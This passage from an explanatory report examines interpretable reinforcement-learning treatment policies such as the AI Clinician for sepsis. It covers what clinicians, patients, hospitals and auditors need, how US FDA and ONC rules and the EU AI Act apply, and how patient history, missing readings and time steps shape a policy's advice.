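where $Q$ also takes later deviations into account. In the toy sepsis model, suppose that the next shift saves 80 per cent of patients in the intermediate state when it follows the policy and 20 per cent when it doesn't. The first action is then worth 0.44 + 0.42$\theta$. It beats the alternative that saves 60 per cent outright if the next shift follows the policy more than about 38 per cent of the time. Nobody will know $\theta$ exactly in advance, so Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend testing a policy over a range of values before using it.

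Their basic model still simplifies what the negotiators did by assuming that a clinician chooses between two complete actions. Accepting half a recommendation can produce a combination that neither the policy nor usual practice would have chosen. If few past patients received that combination, the records contain little evidence about it. A two-hour delay is even harder to evaluate because the AI Clinician has no actions shorter than four hours.

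### What patients want to know

Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning and health at Cambridge, told a 2020 conference that clinicians want to know why a treatment was given and patients want to know how to get well soon, according to HealthExec's *Healthcare AI players advised to see explainability as 'tailored interpretability'*. Interviews with patients in long-term treatment suggest that they want to know more, especially about what comes next.

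*Unmet information needs and knowledge gaps in cancer patients* (2025) found that six of 21 people taking cancer drugs by mouth had no idea how their treatment would continue or how likely it was to succeed. They wanted to hear about alternatives in case it failed. Patients on immunotherapy and similar treatments also wanted this in *The Idea of Being Without It is Frightening* (2025), and one felt that knowing the later options would restore some control. *A qualitative study exploring participants' experiences of the SCOPE2 trial* (2025) found that some participants in this oesophageal cancer trial were unsure even of the order and length of the planned steps.

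A written policy is well suited to answering such questions because it already specifies what to do if the patient's condition changes. The interviews show that patients want a fallback, but there is less evidence on whether they want to know exactly what would change the plan, such as a particular scan result.

Patients also want to discuss how a treatment will affect their lives. *Satisfaction with treatment decision-making and long-term experiences of life-prolonging treatments* (2026) followed men with advanced prostate cancer through up to three successive treatments. At the start of the first treatment, the men gave physicians' communication a median rating of 34 out of 36, but gave conversations about daily activities, relationships and emotions a median of 6 out of 12. The rating for these conversations barely improved with later treatments. In *Time to subsequent therapy (TTST) as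 an endpoint in clinical studies* (2026), patients, relatives and advocates asked for treatment discussions to cover fears, daily life and plans such as having children.

A policy's reward may leave out outcomes that matter to patients. The AI Clinician's reward is based only on survival, so a patient who would accept a slightly lower chance of survival to avoid lasting disability could get the wrong advice. Doctors also disagree about goals. In the 2026 sepsis study, one fellow called mortality the appropriate outcome, while another thought more about getting patients off vasopressors.

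Patients disagree about how much they need to know about the AI. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), 31 of 42 participants thought it was important for a clinician to explain how an AI result had led to a decision. Patients and their supporters in *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (2026) wanted to review the AI's output with the doctor. But some men in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) saw AI as the doctor's tool and felt no need to hear about it. A minority of the 20 radiotherapy patients in *The Burden of Treatment* (2025) felt overloaded by the information they were given. A short account of the plan, with more detail for those who ask, would suit these preferences better than a full explanation for everyone.

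All of this evidence is indirect. The studies of treatment courses mostly involved small groups of cancer patients whose doctors had chosen the treatment, and much of the work on AI concerned diagnosis or prediction. None of these studies tested whether patients could understand a computed policy that would guide their care over time. People with septic shock may be unable to discuss their treatment at all, and it is also unclear what their relatives would want to know.

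### What hospitals need before they approve a policy

A hospital protocol needs instructions that an experienced doctor and a new night nurse will carry out in the same way. *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* (2011) calls a protocol explicit if it is detailed enough to remove variation between clinicians while still responding to each patient's data. Alan Morris of the University of Utah writes in an abstract for the *2023 MCBK global meeting* that most decision aids do not meet this standard, because they leave clinicians to fill in missing logic, which clinicians do differently.

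Orders for drugs that nurses adjust continuously, such as vasopressors, show how much detail a hospital may need. For these orders, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, lists the drug and its route, the starting rate, the size and frequency of each change, the maximum rate and the clinical goal. Baker, Campbell and Petrovic report in *Proper Titration Orders Are Essential for Patient Safety* that missing or ignored limits are the most common type of error with such infusions.

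The AI Clinician's table would not meet this standard. It gives a dose level for the next four hours but doesn't specify a blood-pressure goal, or how much and how often to adjust the dose within that time. Its top level covers the highest quarter of recorded doses and doesn't set a safe maximum. A committee would have to add these rules, and the value estimated for the original policy would then no longer apply exactly to the treatment patients received.

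Too much detail can also cause harm. According to a survey of nurses reported by AONL, an American organisation of nurse leaders, the Joint Commission's 2017 rules on these orders created moral dilemmas and safety concerns. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses reports that the commission later gave clinicians more leeway. A protocol therefore has to make clear which limits are fixed and where staff may use their judgement.

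The committee also has to decide how much of the policy to approve. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest having experts extract particular recommendations, test each one for a specific type of patient, and introduce them in stages. This would give up some of the personalisation that makes a computed policy attractive. It would also require checking that the selected recommendations still work when clinicians follow usual practice for every other decision, since Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example illustrates that they may not.

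### What auditors need to see

Researchers who audit practice start with the behaviour policy, the policy clinicians followed in the records. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (2024) describes using a model of this policy to explain current practice, make practice more uniform, and evaluate new policies. A readable model helps an auditor notice that the records are missing something. If patients with identical readings received very different doses, for example, clinicians may have been acting on an examination that nobody recorded. In the same study, readable models performed about as well overall as black-box ones, so auditors may not have to give up much accuracy.

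*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds a new policy from the treatments that clinicians most often chose in each state, optionally taking outcomes into account. Because the new policy stays close to current practice, the records contain more evidence about it. In tests on rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis data, these policies had higher estimated values on average than current practice.

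But common practice isn't necessarily good practice. Three clinicians in the 2023 study worried that showing what others had done would steer beginners towards common mistakes. Records also combine different styles of treatment. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues found dramatic variation even between intensive-care units in one hospital system. Suppose one unit gives a lot of fluid early and removes it later, while another restricts fluid from the start. A policy that picks the most common action in each state could combine the beginning of one approach with the end of the other, producing a course of treatment that neither unit has tried. An auditor therefore has to be able to trace whole courses of treatment back to real patients, as well as check individual actions.

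### From needs to design features

The table lists the features that a policy, or the material supplied with it, should have to meet these needs. The evidence is weakest for the rows on patients.

| Who needs it | What they must be able to tell | What the policy must have |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside clinicians | Whether to accept one part of the advice, or delay it | Separate values for each treatment, and for giving treatments together or in turn |
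| Bedside clinicians | What to do after seeing how the patient responds | A time for reassessment and a next action for each likely response |
| Bedside clinicians | Whether the dose makes clinical sense | Doses in familiar units and realistic amounts |
| Bedside clinicians | What the policy doesn't take into account | A list of its inputs, and of bedside findings that should overrule it |
| Bedside clinicians and protocol writers | Why the advice departs from guidelines | A flag on each departure, with the reason and the number of similar patients |
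| Bedside clinicians and hospital committees | Whether the policy improves outcomes | Trial results, or a plain statement that there are none |
| Hospital committees | What happens if staff follow only some of the advice | Estimated values for several levels of adherence |
| Patients and relatives | What comes next, and what happens if treatment fails | A short plan in plain language, including the fallback options |
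| Patients and relatives | Which goals the policy puts first | A reward stated in words, and alternatives for patients with other priorities |
| Protocol writers | Whether different staff would carry it out in the same way | Explicit starting doses, adjustments, limits and goals, with room for judgement marked |
| Auditors | How the policy differs from current practice, and on what evidence | A readable model of the behaviour policy, with patient counts for actions and whole courses of treatment |

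## What does the law require people to be able to understand?

A hospital can ask a developer for every feature in that table, but the law requires much less. Neither American nor European law requires a treatment policy to have a rule people can read. In the United States, a developer who lets doctors review the basis of each recommendation may be able to avoid medical-device regulation. In the European Union, a developer has to help hospitals interpret and oversee the policy, even if no one can read its rule.

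### The American test for unregulated software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

- **Inputs:** it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements.
- **Information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
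- **Recommendations:** it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- **Independent review:** it is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Only the last criterion is about understanding. Software that fails any of the four is a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to clear or approve it before sale. But the test does not require a device to be understandable, so a developer with an opaque policy and strong trial results can still seek approval. Only software for professionals can pass the test, so software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device however well its recommendations are explained.

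The FDA explains how it applies the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the review criterion in other ways. The FDA advises them to provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be
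- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant details about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values

The guidance gives the example of a program that ranks cancer drugs using outcomes from clinical studies. The program can stay outside device regulation because the doctor receives the full study reports, the reasons for the ranking and the studies that best match the patient. In a second example, a similar program for depression is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. Software that uses machine learning can also stay outside device regulation, since the FDA includes machine learning among the methods that a developer might describe.

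### One recommendation, and how quickly the doctor needs it

Before 2026, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, unregulated software could offer only a list of treatments. The FDA still considers a specific treatment output or directive to fail the recommendations criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends not to enforce the device rules. For example, software could recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA could reverse this enforcement policy without a change in the statute.

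A treatment policy usually has a single top-ranked action, but the alternatives may also be clinically appropriate. When two actions have similar estimated values, a doctor could reasonably choose either. Instead of showing only the top action, the developer could show a ranked list, which the FDA accepts. Sivaraman and colleagues' chart of five treatments was close to such a list.

The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis. It also considers how automated the software is, because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. They may follow bad advice, or fail to act because there was no alert. The FDA expects this to get worse when they are in a hurry. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*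 (2026) points out that the agency has still not defined "time critical". The FDA's examples give some indication of what it means. The lenient approach to single recommendations can cover software that predicts future cardiovascular events, but not software that predicts one within 24 hours.

The FDA's position assumes that review happens at the moment of decision. But a doctor could study a short tree policy in advance, as ward staff learn an insulin chart, and then check a recommendation in seconds. The statutory criterion doesn't specify when the review must happen. Under the FDA's interpretation, however, even a policy that every doctor on the unit knows by heart would fail the criterion if the decision were urgent.

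### A sepsis policy and a blood-pressure policy

We can apply the test to a sepsis policy like the AI Clinician and to a policy for reviewing a patient's blood-pressure drugs once a year.

| Criterion | Sepsis doses every four hours | Blood-pressure drugs once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Probably fails, because it analyses repeated vital signs from intensive care | Passes if it uses readings from clinic visits, but probably not if it analyses a continuous monitor |
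| Information | Laboratory results qualify, but repeated vital signs probably don't | Clinic readings, test results and guidelines qualify |
| Recommendations | Fails with one dose combination, could pass with a ranked list | Passes with a ranked list, and the FDA may tolerate a single drug if no other is appropriate |
| Independent review | Fails when the decision is urgent | Can pass if the doctor receives the basis for the advice |

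The sepsis policy would almost certainly be a device. The FDA classifies software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, along with software that uses hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating. A better explanation on the screen would not change that, because the policy would still analyse the same inputs and the doctor would still be in a hurry.

A sepsis program limited to less urgent decisions might go unregulated. The guidance also describes a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluid. The FDA would not regulate that program as long as it also met the review criterion. A sepsis developer could offer something similar for recovering patients, but would have to drop the urgent vasopressor decisions. This may be a reasonable trade, since the teams that Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues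 observed wanted help with the later stages of treatment.

The yearly policy has a much better chance, though that depends on where its advice comes from. The FDA's hypertension example matches a patient to current guidelines, which the doctor can look up. If the policy is computed from hospital records, there may be no guideline to compare it with. The developer would then need to describe the method, data and validation, and should probably show how similar patients fared. The guidance includes a partial precedent, a program for chronic lung disease that compares a patient's daily step count with those of similar patients in its database.

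### What happens to the American disclosure rules

Another set of American rules has required developers to disclose information about predictive tools, but that requirement is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health-record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to supply 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. These cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, training data, performance and known risks, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. Users also had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

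ONC's HTI-5 rule removes these attributes, often called model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it also removes the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools and to keep that work up to date. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

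ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public commenters opposed the change, and that some replied that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and govern software. This is a good reply, because a committee deciding whether to approve a policy needs the information before the first patient is treated, and low use at the bedside doesn't show that committees ignored it.

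Relying on the FDA also leaves a gap, because the FDA doesn't review software that passes its own test. The yearly blood-pressure policy could soon be exempt from both device review and the certification rules on disclosure. Its developer would still have to meet the statutory criterion on independent review, but would be the first to judge whether it had. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to record how often staff overrule a tool. For a treatment policy, that record would also help a hospital estimate $\theta$, the probability that clinicians follow a recommendation.

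### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has no exemption for software whose basis a doctor can review. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A health-care system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that EU device law requires an outside body to assess. Software that informs treatment decisions normally needs such an assessment, so the sepsis and blood-pressure policies would probably both be high-risk. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed health-care uses include deciding who is eligible for public health services, setting prices for health insurance, and triaging emergency patients.

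Article 13 requires the developer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, required inputs and arrangements for human oversight. They must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only where applicable. A developer could therefore comply by supplying a post-hoc explanation of an opaque policy, as long as the hospital could still interpret the output properly.

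Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output, and overrule or stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. The measures have to be proportionate to the risk and the setting, so a sepsis treatment policy should need stronger ones than one for yearly medication reviews. Only experiments can show whether clinicians actually catch unsafe advice with these measures in place.

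Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is also limited to systems with uses listed in Annex III, which excludes most treatment policies because they would be high-risk as medical devices instead. If software places a patient at the back of an emergency queue, the patient could have a right to an explanation under Article 86. A patient whose sepsis treatment follows a computed policy generally would not, though other laws, such as those on consent to treatment, may still entitle them to information.

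The high-risk rules do not yet apply, because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the uses in Annex III as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists medical devices among those products. Most treatment policies will therefore have until August 2028 to comply.

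### Do the rules reach the whole course of treatment?

The FDA's test and Article 86 address a single recommendation or decision, but a policy chooses each action partly on the basis of the actions that could follow it. Suppose a blood-pressure policy can start a patient on drug A, which works for 50 per cent of patients in the first year, or drug B, which works for 60 per cent. If A fails, adding drug C works for 80 per cent of the remaining patients. If B fails, the best next step works for only 30 per cent. Assuming that patients who respond stay well, starting with A controls blood pressure in 90 per cent of patients after two years (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), and starting with B does so in 72 per cent (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3). The policy therefore recommends A, but a doctor who sees only the first-year results will think the recommendation is a mistake.

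The FDA's list of advised disclosures doesn't mention later steps. But the reason for starting with A is the plan to add C, so a doctor who can't see the plan can't review the basis for the recommendation. On what seems the natural reading, the statute therefore already requires developers of sequential policies to disclose more than the guidance advises. Article 13 supports a similar argument in Europe, since a hospital can hardly make appropriate use of the advice to start A without knowing which follow-up it assumes. Neither provision states this outright, and a developer could argue that a summary of the method and its overall results is enough.

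The FDA's guidance does allow for plans. In one of its examples, a program drafts a treatment plan for patients with cognitive impairment, and a professional reviews, revises and finalises it. Other programs list options for follow-up. But a policy's plan is never final, because the policy issues a new recommendation whenever the patient's state changes. A doctor could review and accept ten yearly recommendations, each with a sound basis, without anyone considering whether the ten made sense together as a course of treatment.

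Article 14 has a similar limitation. It calls for a way to stop a system safely, which makes sense for a machine that can come to rest. But if a doctor switches off a sepsis policy halfway through treatment, the patient is still on the dose it last recommended. To take over safely, the doctor needs to know what the policy was going to recommend next and which earlier doses were based on that plan. A developer could include this information in the oversight measures, but the article doesn't specifically require it.

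Updates can undermine a plan even if every version of the policy is easy to review. Suppose the developer retrains the blood-pressure policy after a patient has started A, and the new version no longer recommends C. If the treatment it recommends instead works for only 30 per cent of patients in whom A has failed, starting with A will control blood pressure in 65 per cent of patients overall, and B would have been the better choice. The doctor may have reviewed a sound recommendation each year and still be unable to see that the second removed the reason for the first.

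For software outside device regulation, the FDA's guidance deals with updates mainly by advising developers to keep their medical sources current and display them prominently. The certification rules went further and required developers to describe how they would maintain and monitor a predictive tool, but HTI-5 removes that duty. For devices, American law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes. In Europe, Article 13 requires instructions to describe changes that the developer had planned when the system was first assessed. A high-risk system already on the market when the new European rules begin to apply generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, so developers will have to decide whether retraining a policy counts as a significant change. None of these provisions specifically requires anyone to check how an update affects patients who are partway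 through treatment.

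## How should a policy represent the patient's past, the time between decisions and the doses?

A readable policy can use only a few inputs, but a patient's history grows with every visit. Even with only two possible test results and two possible treatments per visit, ten visits could produce more than a million different histories. Designers therefore have to decide how much of the past the policy will use. They also decide how often it will give advice and in what units it will state a dose. These choices, which can look like data preparation, determine which recommendations the policy can make and what reason a doctor will see for each one.

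A useless treatment can look effective if the state omits a confounder, which is a fact that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 200 sepsis patients have similar readings, and half of them have a history of heart failure. Clinicians give a lot of fluid to 80 of the 100 patients without heart failure and to 20 of the 100 with it. Suppose also that the extra fluid makes no difference, and that 90 per cent of the patients without heart failure survive, compared with 50 per cent of those with it. Then 82 of the 100 patients who received a lot of fluid survive, compared with 58 of the 100 who did not. If the state omits heart failure, the evaluation will wrongly show that the fluid saves 24 patients in every hundred. Adding more records of the same kind would not correct this error, and would make the estimate look more certain.

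### How much history a readable model needs

In *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, Anton Matsson and colleagues tested different summaries of the patient's past on four kinds of decision: whether to order a brain scan for suspected Alzheimer's disease (1,605 patients), which drugs to give for rheumatoid arthritis (4,391), and how to treat sepsis (20,932) and flare-ups of chronic lung disease (7,977) in intensive care. The models predicted what clinicians did (the behaviour policy), not which treatments would have been better.

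Two simple ways to summarise a history by hand are truncation, which keeps only the last few visits, and aggregation, which reduces the whole past to totals, averages or maximums, such as the worst disease score so far. Alternatively, a neural network can read the full sequence and learn its own summary. The table gives each model's AUROC as a percentage. AUROC measures how well a model ranks the choices that clinicians made above those they did not. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

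| Model and what it uses | Alzheimer's | Arthritis | Sepsis | Lung disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, current readings | 53.9 | 58.8 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Decision tree, last treatment | 53.8 | 94.7 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Decision tree, both | 54.3 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| Decision tree, both plus totals over the past | 65.0 | 96.5 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| Prototype model, full history | 66.7 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 96.2 |
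| Recurrent neural network, full history | 68.0 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.5 |

An ordinary decision tree given the latest readings, the last treatment and a few totals does about as well as the neural network in arthritis and lung disease, and trails it by about three points in the other two conditions. Adding two earlier visits in full changes the tree's score by no more than 0.3 points, so designers can leave out most of the detail of earlier visits.

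The prototype model nearly closes the gap in sepsis, but it is readable in a weaker sense. It compares the patient with a small set of real past patients and predicts from the similarities. A doctor can look up those patients, but a neural network calculates the similarities, so the doctor can't easily check why the model treats two patients as alike.

The second row of the table shows that a tree using only the last treatment scores above 90 in three of the four tasks, because clinicians mostly continue what they were doing. A model can therefore score well without capturing changes in treatment, which are the decisions that matter most. Matsson and colleagues checked this by grouping sepsis patients according to how fast a warning score based on their vital signs was changing. A simple model using only the last treatment scored 9 to 11 per cent below the prototype model in the groups with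 the fastest changes, and about 7 per cent below it for steadier patients. Adding current readings and totals cut the gap to roughly 3 per cent in every group.

In a separate analysis of arthritis visits where the treatment changed, a decision tree needed around 30 leaves to be near-optimal. That is too many for most people to remember at once, although the path for any one patient was fairly short.

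A vague summary also weakens off-policy evaluation. A common method divides by the probability that clinicians would give each recorded treatment, then multiplies the results over the course. If a model gives each recorded treatment a probability of 0.9 over ten visits, the product is about 3. If a poorer summary lowers the probability to 0.7, the product is about 35, and a few patients with very large products can dominate the estimate. In the arthritis data, the products grew much faster when the model used only the last treatment, with or without the current readings.

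None of the models reached 70 for Alzheimer's scans. Clinicians may have relied on unrecorded facts, or hospitals may have had different habits, and a better summary of the recorded history can't fix either problem.

### One patient, two summaries

A made-up arthritis patient in the same study shows how summarizing a patient's history affects the advice. The patient has five yearly visits, from age 65 to 69, with disease activity of 4.7, 10.5, 7.2, 8.4 and 9.1. The chart records cancer at 66 and 67 but not afterwards. The patient started on a TNF inhibitor, a common type of arthritis drug, then took methotrexate alone for two years, and has now taken both for a year.

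Suppose a policy has an invented rule for patients whose disease activity is above 8 on a TNF inhibitor. If the cancer input is "yes", the rule switches them to a different biological drug. Otherwise, it switches them to a JAK inhibitor, another type of drug.

| | Latest visit only | Latest visit plus "ever" flags |
|---|---|---|
| Disease activity | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Cancer input | No | Yes |
| Advice | Switch to a JAK inhibitor | Switch to a different biological drug |
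| Stated reason | Activity above 8 on a TNF inhibitor, no cancer | Activity above 8 on a TNF inhibitor, history of cancer |

The rule is equally easy to read in both columns, and each stated reason correctly describes how the policy reached its advice. But a doctor who reads "no cancer" in the first column could reasonably think the patient has never had cancer. The label should at least be "no cancer recorded at this visit".

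A policy that keeps the last three visits would still include the cancer record from age 67. A year later that record would drop out and the advice would switch to the JAK inhibitor, even if nothing about the patient had changed. The "ever" flags avoid this but lose the order of events. They are the same for a patient who restarted a TNF inhibitor last year and one who has taken it all along, though a doctor might want to give the first patient more time.

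### When a reading is missing

Even the "latest reading" may not be recent. Matsson and colleagues filled most gaps by carrying forward the last recorded value, which is a common approach. If nobody has taken a reading today, a rule that uses it is testing an old value or a guess, and the doctor may not realise it.

Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, train models to ask for missing readings as rarely as possible. They define a model's missingness reliance, $\rho$, as the share of patients for whom it needs at least one value that is missing. Training then minimises

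$$\text{prediction error}+\alpha\,\rho,$$

where a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on avoiding gaps. For a tree, only the questions on the patient's own path count, so the algorithm can place a rarely measured reading on a branch where doctors usually measure it.

One example is a tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment. An ordinary tree starts with the result of a brain scan, which 77 per cent of patients don't have. The new tree starts with a short memory and thinking test and uses the scan result only for patients who do badly on the test, all of whom have had a scan. Reliance on missing values falls from 77 per cent to zero, and the AUROC barely changes, from 0.74 to 0.73. The new tree is also closer to how a clinic works.

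The gains for trees were smaller across the main experiments than this example suggests. Ordinary trees already avoided most missing values, and the new method cut their reliance on them by an average of 4.4 percentage points. For linear models, which use every input for every patient, it cut reliance by 66 points. When the task was to predict high blood pressure, the method cut the share of patients for whom the linear model needed a missing value from 100 to 0.4 per cent, and the model's AUROC fell only from 85.1 to 84.5.

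Sometimes a decision tree gives the same answer whatever a missing value is, for instance because both branches end in the same action. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) describes a way to find all such cases, so that nobody has to fill in a value that makes no difference.

The training method depends on values being missing in a pattern. If 30 per cent of patients lack a blood test by chance and the model always uses that test, no rearrangement of the tree will bring reliance on missing values below 30 per cent. The pattern also has to hold after the hospital starts using the model. This is a bigger problem for treatment policies than for the one-off predictions that Stempfle and colleagues tested, because a policy can change which tests doctors order and so undo the pattern.

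### Beliefs and memories

A total or a maximum only crudely represents a doctor's view of a patient's past. Two methods from overlapping teams try to model that view more directly. Like the study of history summaries, both describe what clinicians already do, but designers can also use such descriptions to build new policies.

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, describe INTERPOLE, which they first presented in 2021. It assumes that a doctor carries a belief $b$, a probability for each condition the patient might have. After action $a$ and result $z$, the belief in condition $s'$ becomes

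$$b_{t+1}(s')\propto\sum_s b_t(s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)\,O(z\mid a,s').$$

$T$ is how likely the doctor thinks the patient is to move from condition $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is how likely the doctor thinks the result would be if the patient were in condition $s'$. The sign $\propto$ means the beliefs are then scaled to add up to 1. INTERPOLE infers all these numbers from the records, and the doctor's probabilities don't have to be correct.

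For example, suppose a doctor believes a patient has a 30 per cent chance of having dementia and orders a scan, which shows brain shrinkage. The doctor thinks that 80 per cent of people with dementia have this result, as do 20 per cent of people without dementia. If the patient's condition hasn't changed, the doctor's belief rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent.

INTERPOLE gives each action a point in the space of beliefs, and the most likely action is the one whose point is nearest the doctor's current belief. If "no scan" sits at 10 per cent and "scan" at 50 per cent, the boundary between them is at 30 per cent, and our doctor orders another scan. At 95 per cent, the nearest point is still "scan", although the diagnosis is nearly settled and another scan would add little. A third condition, mild impairment, gives the model more ways to place these points. Even so, Pace, Chan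 and van der Schaar (2022) found in *POETREE* that the policy INTERPOLE learned from the Alzheimer's records did not capture the drop in scans after a dementia diagnosis.

Their alternative, also called POETREE, is a decision tree with a memory. At each visit the tree gives an action, a forecast of the next readings and a short list of numbers to carry to the next visit. Those numbers shift the tree's cut-offs. If a question depends mainly on reading $z$ with a positive weight $w$, the patient goes right when

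$$z>-\frac{b+m}{w},$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset and $m$ is the contribution from memory. With $b=-2$ and $w=1$, the cut-off is 2 for a patient whose memory contributes nothing, and 1.5 for one whose memory contributes 0.5. The doctor sees an ordinary tree at each visit, but not necessarily the same tree as last time. In a version for antibiotics, the temperature that counts as a fever depends on the patient's earlier signs of infection.

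POETREE predicted scan orders with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.59 for a recurrent neural network and 0.53 for a tree without history. Each question in that version of POETREE combines many readings. The AUROC fell to 0.59 when Pace and colleagues simplified the tree to one reading per question, the version a doctor would read.

The tree it beat was also a weak baseline, because it used no history. When Matsson and colleagues added totals over the past to an ordinary tree's inputs, it scored higher than trees with a memory on all four of their tasks. The difference was small for Alzheimer's scans (65.0 against 62.8) and large for sepsis (92.3 against 77.0). On this evidence, a designer should try simple totals first.

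### What five physicians preferred

Pace and colleagues asked five practising British clinicians to score each model out of ten for how well they could understand its decision process. The tree without history averaged 9.3, POETREE 8.3, INTERPOLE 7.3 and the recurrent network 0.3. All five gave the same order of preference, and none knew which model was the researchers' own.

Their comments are more useful than the scores. They said a flow chart was closest to how they work. They found it unclear how INTERPOLE turned readings into beliefs, and thought its triangular chart hid the usual progression from normal to mild impairment to dementia. They liked how POETREE's tree changed between visits but had trouble interpreting the memory behind it.

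Five opinions are weak evidence, even when they agree. If only 55 per cent of doctors preferred trees, five doctors picked at random would all prefer them about one time in twenty. These five saw a short presentation about one scanning decision, and nobody tested whether they could predict what a model would do next. They saw the recurrent network as tables of eight unexplained numbers per visit, so its score of 0.3 is unsurprising. The clinicians' favourite was the tree that ignored history, although it was among the worst at matching what doctors did. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more participants for a reliable result.

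### How long each step should last

In arthritis, visits provide natural decision points several months apart. Matsson contrasts this with sepsis, where treatment and monitoring are continuous and the designer has to divide time into steps. Most designers copy the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies, 11 of which used this interval, although clinicians have objected to committing to a risky treatment for that long.

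A long time step hides the order of events within it. If a patient's blood pressure falls in the first hour and recovers after a drug in the second, the four-hour average may look normal. A long step can also hide how the dose changed. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) set out the grid that became standard, which records the total fluid but only the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour window. A patient who briefly needed a high rate therefore gets the same label as one who stayed on it throughout. If the policy recommends a "high" dose and a nurse gives that rate steadily for four hours, the patient could receive much more of the drug than many of the patients whose data led to the recommendation.

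Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. They scaled the fluid levels to the length of the step, so that the top level was always at least 500 millilitres an hour. They also translated each policy's actions to test it on data cut into other step lengths. Survival carried a reward of 100, and the clinicians' policy had a value of 94.1. On hourly data, the estimated values were 95.8 for the policy trained with one-hour steps, 96.3 for two-hour steps, 97.6 for four-hour steps and 93.3 for eight-hour steps. The four-hour policy's estimate was the highest, but after reweighting it had an effective sample size of only 26 patients.

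When they tested on four-hour data instead, all four policies scored within a point of each other. A second training method, which used a different model of clinicians' behaviour, produced a different pattern. Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps with the first method were the most stable and did best overall, but the differences are small and many of the confidence intervals overlap. Their results are good evidence against treating four hours as a safe default, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

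Shorter steps also make a policy harder to evaluate. A 72-hour stay has 18 four-hour decisions or 72 hourly ones, and each extra decision is another chance for the policy to differ from what clinicians did. The effective number of patients behind an estimate reached more than 350 with eight-hour data but only about 80 with hourly data. Choosing shorter steps to match the pace of bedside care may therefore leave less evidence that the policy's advice is good.

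### How to state a dose

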